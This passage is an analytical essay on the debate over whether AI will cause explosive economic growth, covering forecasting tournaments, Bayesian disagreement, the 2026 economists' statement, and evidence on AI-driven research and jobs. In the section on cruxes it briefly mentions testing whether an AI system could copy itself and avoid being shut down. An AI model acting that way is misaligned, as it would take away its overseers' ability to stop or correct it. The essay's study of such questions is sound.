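Besiroglu accepted that condition, which narrowed the dispute to the speed of automation. He argued that partial automation would be enough if it happened quickly. Even if a quarter of all tasks remained beyond AI, automating the rest might raise output ten- or a hundredfold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives similar figures if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks: about 7 times with an elasticity of 0.3, 16 times with 0.5 and 100 times with 0.7. A sixteenfold rise means growth of 20 percent a year if it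 takes 15 years, but only 2.8 percent a year if it takes a century.

Clancy replied that machines had already taken over the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and human calculators. He added that rising wages had kept increasing the reward for automating the remaining work, yet growth had not accelerated. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a small piece of production and forced firms to reorganise everything around it, whereas an AI that can do what people do could take over many tasks at once. Firms can also buy computing power much faster than they can find ingenious engineers. He said the computing used to train AI had grown 100-million-fold over the past decade, doubling every six months. (Doubling at that rate for ten years gives only a millionfold increase.) Clancy pointed out that this increase had not shown up in economic growth either. Besiroglu's argument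 was stronger on this point, because they had agreed to suppose an AI unlike any earlier machine.

Clancy's best guess was that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow such an AI down. Physical work, regulation and a preference for human company were familiar ones. Others came from the time it takes to gather data, since crops take months to grow and diseases take years to progress. A robot learning a trade that nobody has written down may have to learn as slowly as an apprentice. Some intelligence also goes into contests that produce nothing overall, such as those between rival advertisers or political parties.

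Besiroglu thought researchers could avoid many delays by running experiments side by side. They could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again a year later. He also doubted that governments could keep AI out for long, because the cost of training a given model was falling by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later. He asked critics to name a raw material that is vital, has no substitute and cannot be supplied in ten times the quantity.

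Clancy argued that many bottlenecks add up, without claiming that any single one would be decisive. If there were 20 obstacles, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being overcome in time, the chance of overcoming all of them in time would be only 36 percent. But the chances are not independent, since an AI good enough to remove one obstacle would probably help with others. Also, few of the items on Clancy's list could hold back a whole economy.

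Besiroglu finished by calling anything from 25 to 75 percent a reasonable estimate. Clancy still expected AI to make growth faster but not explosive, and offered no new number. He proposed that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

### The 2022 tournament

Two people are a small sample, and both had published views to defend. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a larger exercise between June and October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on long-term risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants had to explain their forecasts and read each other's explanations. They could also win rewards for predicting what the other group would say, which gave them a reason to understand its arguments.

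For one question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' median fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' median started and ended at 25 percent. The gap between the groups grew from fivefold to tenfold over months of argument.

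The tournament is evidence about how careful generalists, rather than economists, respond to the case for explosive growth. Superforecasters earned the title by making accurate forecasts on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, many of them about world politics, and few probably had a growth model in mind. Economists might have responded differently, though the survey of 2025–26 suggests that they start with similar views.

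Results since then have given little reason to trust one group over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the superforecasters and the experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups sometimes greatly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

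### Two months on one question

Critics of the tournament suspected that people answering dozens of questions had not had time to absorb an unfamiliar argument. So in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed sharply. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were researchers worried about AI. Each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

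The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so the project is only indirect evidence about growth forecasts.

| Median probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

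The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. They proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. By their own estimates, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects of AI, which people often treat as a test of the whole debate, were not strong cruxes.

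Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. They also gave more weight than the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations, to theoretical arguments with several steps.

### Weak arguments and different starting points

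The *Asterisk* essay of August 2026 draws a general lesson from these failures. The magazine published it under its own name, but the author says he took part in the 2023 dialogue and is a sceptic, so he is Clancy. He thinks the arguments are too weak for either side to persuade the other. People's beliefs about explosive growth, he writes, come from "a lifetime of evidence that shapes our starting beliefs", and hardly any of that evidence concerns AI.

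As the essay admits, this is close to circular, since one could define a weak argument as one that changes nobody's mind. Clancy therefore looks at the arguments themselves. He notes that in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth goes to infinity under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. A reader can learn from such a model which assumptions matter, but it cannot move the reader far towards either outcome without evidence for those assumptions.

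Probability theory shows how much weak evidence should matter. Write a probability p as odds, p / (1 − p), so that 5 percent becomes 1 to 19 and 25 percent becomes 1 to 3. Bayes's rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if explosive growth is coming than if it is not. Take two people who start at the tournament's initial medians of 5 and 25 percent, see the same evidence and agree on its strength:

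| Likelihood ratio | First person | Second person | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 40% | 30 |
| 10 | 34% | 77% | 42 |
| 100 | 84% | 97% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 99.7% | 2 |

Modest evidence for explosive growth pushes the two further apart in percentage points, even though both reason perfectly. The second person's odds are 6.3 times the first person's in every row. They agree in practice only when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh both starting points, and nobody had such evidence in 2022 or 2023.

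Clancy's explanation therefore fits the small size of the changes better than their direction. The superforecasters' odds roughly halved during the tournament. If the AI experts had interpreted the same arguments in the same way, their median should have fallen from 25 to about 14 percent, but it did not move. In the follow-up, the two medians moved in opposite directions, which cannot happen if both groups learn the same thing and agree on what it means. Medians are a crude summary, and some participants were reacting to the news or to their own colleagues. Still, the two sides seem to disagree about what counts as evidence, as well as having different starting estimates.

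### Do they mean different things by "AI"?

One rival explanation is that economists and technologists have different machines in mind. An economics professor commenting on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* complained that fellow economists typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be an ordinary technology, "a tool in people's hands". If that were the whole problem, agreeing on a definition would resolve most of the disagreement.

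Argument has not settled the disagreement. Clancy and Besiroglu agreed on a definition at the start and still differed by about 50 percentage points in their probability estimates. In the follow-up, both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent in the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

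Some economists now accept the technologists' view of AI capabilities. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas wrote in September 2026 that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening and would continue. Yet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent. The disagreement here is about how capability turns into output, and about timing, since Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

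Definitions still explain part of the disagreement, because the agreed ones were vague at the most important point. "Most or all tasks" treats "most" and "all" as one case, but they are very different in the model Clancy relied on, where the last few tasks determine whether growth explodes. The follow-up defined powerful AI only by cognitive work, and some sceptics argued that physical abilities would matter too and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people.

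### Do they compare AI with different things?

The two sides may also disagree because they compare AI with different sets of past events, which forecasters call reference classes. In the dialogue, Besiroglu chose the beginnings of farming and industry, while Clancy chose the electric motor and the computer. In the follow-up, one group thought of a world that changes slowly, and the other thought of a more intelligent species displacing others.

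The choice matters even for a single event. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, starts from British figures. Output per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652, and by about 1.02 percent a year between 1850 and 1913. The growth rate had risen roughly fifteenfold, and another increase of that size would take today's 2 percent to about 30 percent.

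Clancy thinks this comparison misleads. Ten times the old average growth rate was only 0.7 percent, and single years with growth that high were relatively common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution. A year of 20 percent growth would be far outside modern experience. He therefore measures the acceleration against the normal variation in growth from year to year. By that measure, an equally large acceleration today would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8 percent.

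So the same event can support a forecast of 30 percent or of 2.8 percent. Clancy's measure is useful for judging how much one year's figures would have surprised people at the time. He has shown that the fifteenfold figure is not enough to support the argument by itself, but his measure makes a lasting change look smaller than it was. The effects of good and bad harvests cancel out over a century, while sustained growth accumulates. At 0.07 percent a year, income per person takes about 990 years to double, and at 1.02 percent it takes 68. Someone in 1650 who had looked only at growth over whole centuries would have found the change astonishing.

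This explanation overlaps with Clancy's, because reference classes partly explain where starting beliefs come from. But people can argue about a reference class, or at least consider a question using someone else's, which they can't easily do with a lifetime of impressions.

### What would separate the explanations

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the two sides disagree mostly because they imagine different machines. Researchers would ask both sides to forecast growth in a world where machines do every task, including physical work, for less than a person costs, and where the law lets firms use them. If economists then gave figures near 20 or 30 percent, that would be the main reason for the disagreement. The survey of 2025–26 came close to this test, but its most advanced scenario covered only "most" tasks.

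If a gap remained, researchers could randomly assign participants to study either the past century of steady growth or the past ten thousand years of acceleration, then ask for their forecasts again. A shift toward the assigned history would suggest that participants had disagreed because they used different reference classes, while little change would suggest that they had deeper differences in their starting beliefs.

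Real events could also provide a test, if both sides commit beforehand to how they would interpret them. One such event would be growth in the richest economies rising to 6 percent and staying there for five years, without a recession to recover from. Each side would write down in advance how likely this is if explosive growth is on its way, and how likely if it is not. If the two sides differ only in their starting beliefs, the ratio of these two probabilities should be similar for both, and an agreed ratio of 100 would bring the two people in the table to 84 and 97 percent. If sceptics instead regarded such growth as a one-off gain from cheap software, and believers regarded it as the start of an explosion, it would not settle the argument.

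The 2023 search for cruxes gives some reason to expect the second result. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the questions most informative to one group were mostly different from those most informative to the other. The worried participants wanted to know whether researchers could make AI systems safe, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would seek power or help create lethal technologies. But those questions were about catastrophe, and nobody has yet asked economists and technologists to write down the same ratios for growth.

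## What had changed by late 2026, and the possible causes

Economists' growth forecasts had hardly moved by early 2026, but what they were willing to sign publicly soon changed. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement called *We Must Act Now*. Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the political left to Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. Acemoglu signed, although his forecast of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest any economist has published. So did Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with him. The two co-direct an MIT centre on the future of work, and all of its co-directors signed, according to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

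The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists four economists as the organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR.

### What signing commits someone to

The four-sentence statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". It gives large-scale job losses as a possible risk and major gains in living standards as a possible benefit. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of transformative AI and to build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

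Because the statement uses verbs like "may" and "could", signing it commits a person to very little about the future. Someone could honestly sign while giving AI a 20 percent chance of becoming radically more powerful within ten years and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of outdoing the Industrial Revolution, or 2 percent overall. The only firm commitment is in the last sentence, about what people must do.

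Even the comparison with the Industrial Revolution implies less growth than it seems to. By Clancy's figures, British output per person grew by about 1.02 percent a year between 1850 and 1913, which nearly doubled it in 63 years. At 2 percent, the usual American rate, the same gain takes 32 years. At 3.5 percent, the median economist's forecast for the 2040s under rapid AI progress, it takes 19. Achieving it in ten years would take growth of 6.6 percent a year. In a note on Noah Smith's *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), the economic historian Brad DeLong made a related complaint. He thought the comparison misleading because the economy has changed much more since 1875 than it did in the century before. The "We Must Act Now" statement gives no growth rate, so its signatories may have very different transformations in mind.

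It also does not mention recursive self-improvement, an intelligence explosion or human extinction. Someone can sign it while believing that human engineers will make AI radically more powerful in the usual way, by building larger data centres and better software.

A white paper that a group of AI researchers published eleven weeks later came closer to endorsing the intelligence explosion. Its authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*), along with one of Anthropic's founders and senior scientists from OpenAI and Microsoft (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They warned that a year's worth of AI progress might happen in weeks, and that a company whose AI matched expert researchers could run the equivalent of millions of them. They also said an explosion was far from certain, because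 of limited computing power, diminishing returns, slow training runs and tasks that are hard to automate. Growth economists had been raising most of these objections for years.

### Reasons for signing and for refusing

Acemoglu wrote that he could not have signed the first version and had helped to revise it, and that he agreed most with the ending, about steering AI. In his view, the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work. These reasons had little to do with runaway growth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that Acemoglu once called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", but now says that recent advances have made him more concerned about disruption in the near term. This change of mind is about jobs and is compatible with his low forecast for productivity.

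Korinek stressed that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, whereas steam, electricity and computers each gave them decades. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence cited uncertainty about the size and timing of the effects. In June, he had told Khanna (2026, *Now you see it, now you don’t*) that the biggest economic transformation in history might barely show up in statistics. An economist with that view could sign the statement and still forecast ordinary growth without contradiction.

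The critics objected mostly to the last sentence. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution accepted that AI might have big effects, but thought it absurd for policymakers to act before they know what they are doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Smith, who writes a newsletter on economics, refused to endorse policies that the organisers had not yet specified. He also doubted that anyone can tell in advance whether an invention will help workers or replace them. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power, and Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would replace human radiologists.

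Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-standing co-author, also declined to sign, and published an edited version of the statement in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026). He thought "may" was too weak and changed it to "is likely to", which made the claim about AI's power stronger than in the version Acemoglu signed. However, he doubted that AI would transform the economy by 2030, and he replaced the call to steer AI with a call to build the ability to respond quickly.

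The list of names is therefore a poor measure of how many economists expect an explosion, or even very powerful AI. The political scientist Dave Karpf, whom a reader quoted under DeLong's note, called the letter "remarkably anodyne" and thought its real message lay in combining an urgent title with famous signatories, several of them known sceptics. He seems right about the text, but the names are some evidence of change, because scholars with reputations to protect were now willing to sign a letter containing a sentence about a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. Economists and business leaders had already issued a public letter on AI's economic effects after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and according to the Future of Life Institute, that one did list specific policies.

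### Direction and speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) breaks the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction (what will happen) with a speed (how soon). By late 2026 many economists accepted the direction of at least the first and third claims, but few accepted the speeds. Those who had studied the question most closely, such as Moll and Imas, could accept an explosion in capabilities without expecting one in economic growth.

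The change that journalists noticed was mostly in economists' views on employment. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Ben Casselman of the *New York Times*, who wrote that economists had often discussed AI "with a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness" but were starting to take possible disruption to the job market seriously. Casselman added that most economists still saw little evidence of it. Shortly before the July statement, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

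### More capable AI and better models

Economists changed their minds at different times. Nordhaus circulated his tests in 2015, and Aghion and his co-authors worked out the conditions for an explosion in 2017, well before anyone had used ChatGPT. Large language models therefore cannot explain why those papers exist, though they probably explain why so many others followed. Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers had been available since 2001 but drew little response from economists, so a formal model was not enough to attract them while the machines it described seemed remote.

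By 2026, academic economists no longer dismissed the intelligence explosion. On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), he recounts telling the economists and central bankers there that the singularity had begun. He meant that AI was starting to speed up science as a whole, which is different from Nordhaus's economic singularity. His examples included AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and viruses that researchers had designed with AI. Clark accepted the economists' evidence that research productivity had been falling for half a century, but argued that AI could reverse the decline by doing some of the researchers' work.

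The IMF's invitation to him was a sign of how seriously economic institutions now took the subject. But more capable AI has changed how much attention economists give the subject much more than it has changed their forecasts. In the 2025–26 survey, economists expected roughly the same AI capabilities as AI specialists did, but still forecast ordinary growth. Herbert Simon held both beliefs in 1965.

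The recent models, such as those by Davidson and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, gave economists who were already paying attention a question they could answer with data. In November 2026, for example, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used figures on AI progress and research spending to estimate a model of recursive self-improvement. According to a summary in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Ten years earlier, an economist with the same doubts would have had no estimate to offer and probably no reason to publish one. The models made the idea easier to take seriously but not more probable, since different parameter values lead to opposite conclusions.

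### AI research inside the laboratories

Signs that AI is already speeding up AI research would be stronger evidence. In September, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes the method:

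1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy.

At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above the level where AI collaborates, and none was at level 5. An obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check the figures.

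Anthropic's chart shows who does the work but not how fast the results improve, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in a reply. He argued that delegating a task is not the same as automating it, and that automating tasks is not the same as speeding up progress, let alone causing an explosion. He pointed to software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

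Jones and Tonetti's formula for bottlenecks gives a rough idea of what 26 percent could mean. Suppose that AI does its share of research tasks at no cost, that the researchers it frees move to the remaining tasks, and that a task's share of the work equals its share of the cost. Research then speeds up by these factors:

| Share of research that AI does | Elasticity between tasks of 0.3 | Elasticity between tasks of 0.5 |
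|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times |

This exaggerates the gain from the work that AI leads, because people still have to supervise it and experiments still need computers, but it leaves out any help AI gives with other tasks. A company could reach 26 percent and see only a moderate speed-up. But the table also gives a reason to doubt Narayanan's expectation that nothing dramatic will happen as the share approaches 100 percent, because most of the gain comes near the end. Narayanan answers that people will always be needed for the work between tasks, which the chart omits because it is hard to specify. If so, the true share is lower than the measured one and may never get close to 100 percent.

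Some evidence suggests that AI progress at Anthropic really has accelerated. In a report of 5 November, METR examined the company's internal data and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Smith notes that outsiders cannot check the report because it relies on data that are not public and on Anthropic's own capability index.

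Tests of complete research projects are less favourable. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's performance improvement. These are early results from a single, demanding comparison. The testers chose a human technique that had already succeeded, and most human researchers who tried to match it in a given week would also fail.

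At the end of November, Google DeepMind attributed recent advances in its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported, and AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next models. Self-improvement could be a major cause of each new gain without making progress any faster. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs ever more research effort just to keep progress steady, and AI may now supply the increase.

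These reports all came after the July statement, so they cannot have caused it. They are more likely to have influenced what economists discussed in the autumn.

### Jobs for young workers

Economists had seen labour-market data earlier, in a form they were used to judging. Brynjolfsson's laboratory works with the payroll company ADP to track 4.6 million American workers in more than 730 occupations. In July, Lichtenberg reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was shrinking by more than 4 percent a year. In an August update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread displacement, but it reported that the employment gap for young workers had widened to 19 percent.

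The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reports conflicting evidence on AI and jobs. A Federal Reserve study found that growth in programming jobs had nearly halved since ChatGPT's launch, leaving about 500,000 fewer jobs than expected after three years. But an earlier university study found that the trouble for programmers and writers began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and the Yale Budget Lab found no effect of AI on the labour market so far. Smith added that the employment rate of Americans aged 20 to 24 was about the same as before ChatGPT.

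Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures. Two record how people use AI at work, and the other three rely on expert judgement, an AI's own ratings or job advertisements. The measures differ most for the occupations that seem most at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. A 19 percent gap on one measure might be much smaller on another.

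Whatever the true effect is, it probably did more than any growth model to bring ordinary labour economists into the debate. They could study it with payroll records and standard methods, without the publication problems that hampered research on the singularity. It also fits the July statement, in which job displacement is the only risk named. But it is hardly evidence about an intelligence explosion. AI could take over many entry-level jobs while improving at a constant pace, and a self-improvement loop could begin in a company with a few thousand employees without affecting national employment.

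### New institutions and company money

In 2026, economists who wanted to study transformative AI had places to do so that had barely existed a decade earlier. Stanford's laboratory lists the economics of transformative AI as a research field and maintains the tracker of Nordhaus's indicators. METR employs Cunningham, and GovAI employs Tadepalli. A conference at the University of Virginia in December 2025 ended with a lecture by Korinek on how quickly AI could reshape the economy. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) traces many of the ideas in the statement to the discussion there. These institutions pay for work that economics journals have been slow to publish. They are also partly a result of the interest they now encourage, so it is hard to say how much change they caused by themselves.

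Younger researchers, such as Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, have written much of the recent work. The economists who completed the 2025–26 survey were also younger than those invited, so the subject may appeal more to people early in their careers. But a change of generation cannot be the main explanation. Nordhaus was 74 when he circulated his first draft, Charles Jones has worked on the returns to research since the 1990s, Brynjolfsson and McAfee have written about AI for 15 years, and the sixteen laureates were also well established.

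The most awkward possible cause is that AI companies now employ some of the economists. Korinek headed Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic while helping to organise the statement. The chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, as did Clark, Jeff Dean of Google, Noam Brown and Sarah Friar of OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation. Brynjolfsson and McAfee co-founded Workhelix, which helps organisations understand how AI is changing them. All of these people could benefit financially if the public believes AI will transform the economy.

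This is a conflict of interest, but it does not push everyone in the same direction. A company that sells AI gains when investors think its products are powerful, and loses when governments regulate them or workers fear them. The weekend before the statement appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was fairly sure that AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also begun to describe automation as something that makes workers more productive. McAfee, also a co-founder of Workhelix, has the same stake in the company but refused to sign. Korinek and Trammell surveyed growth models in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so Korinek's interest in the subject did not come from his employer. Company salaries also can't explain most of the other signatures, such as those of Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke.

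The conflict matters more for the evidence than for the signatures. The 26 percent estimate and the fourfold gain in engineers' productivity both come from Anthropic, and so does much of the data on how people use AI at work. Only the laboratories can observe their own research, so an economist who wants to study it needs their permission or a job with them. Economists who get either have a reason to be tactful about findings that would embarrass the laboratory. The planned access for outside evaluators would reduce this problem if the evaluators can publish what they find.

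On the evidence so far, AI's growing ability is the most likely reason that a minority subject became common after 2022, and early signs of trouble for young workers probably widened its audience. The models led some economists to look beyond jobs to self-improvement. But nobody has asked a large group of economists what changed their minds, so this ranking of causes rests mainly on timing and on what a few prominent people have said.

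### The arguments of autumn 2026

Sceptics remained, but they relied more on numerical estimates. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author rather than an economist, published the fullest recent case against an imminent explosion, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

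Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose central figures imply that the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself. A weaker loop still amplifies progress. If its strength is constant, an improvement of ten points from outside the loop leads to a smaller further improvement, which leads to a still smaller one, and so on. The total is between 11 and 12.5 points on Naam's estimate, and 25 on the central figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

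Naam cites OpenAI data in which AI can automate only short stretches of the research process. He also argues that progress needs exponentially more computing power and money, that better AI may be needed just to keep up the current pace, and that there is no sign of runaway acceleration. The last point has become harder to defend, because METR's November report found an acceleration at Anthropic, and Garicano and Imas, who share his doubts, found that AI progress in general had sped up. They also found that each unit of progress had become more expensive, which supports the rest of Naam's argument. Naam wrote that he could be wrong, noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asked for better data.

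Dwarkesh Patel took the opposite view in November. He argued that AI research resembles mathematics, because in both fields a computer can check many of the results and persistence helps. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress in AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he conceded that current models lack some basic abilities to learn on the job and that this limits their usefulness in ordinary office work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030.

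The comparison with mathematics is a good argument against assuming that AI will stay weak at research, but it is less convincing about how fast AI will improve. A computer can check a proof almost as soon as it is written, whereas researchers may have to train a large model to test an idea for improving it. The agents in Owen and Bye's test fell far short even though they could measure their results.

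Smith doubted that the answer matters much for safety. In his November essay he complained that nearly every discussion of AI safety he came across was about whether recursive self-improvement was close and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion, which he thought was probably the wrong question. One reason, which he had given earlier in his introduction to Naam's essay, was that AI is superhuman in many respects and will look godlike by 2040 "whether or not it explodes into an actual god in 2027".

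Smith is right that disproving an explosion would not make advanced AI safe. An AI that helps someone attack a power grid is dangerous no matter how slowly engineers developed it. But if such an AI arrives in 2040 instead of 2027, people have thirteen more years to test safeguards, pass laws and learn from smaller accidents. The September white paper's main concern about an explosion was that it would take that time away.
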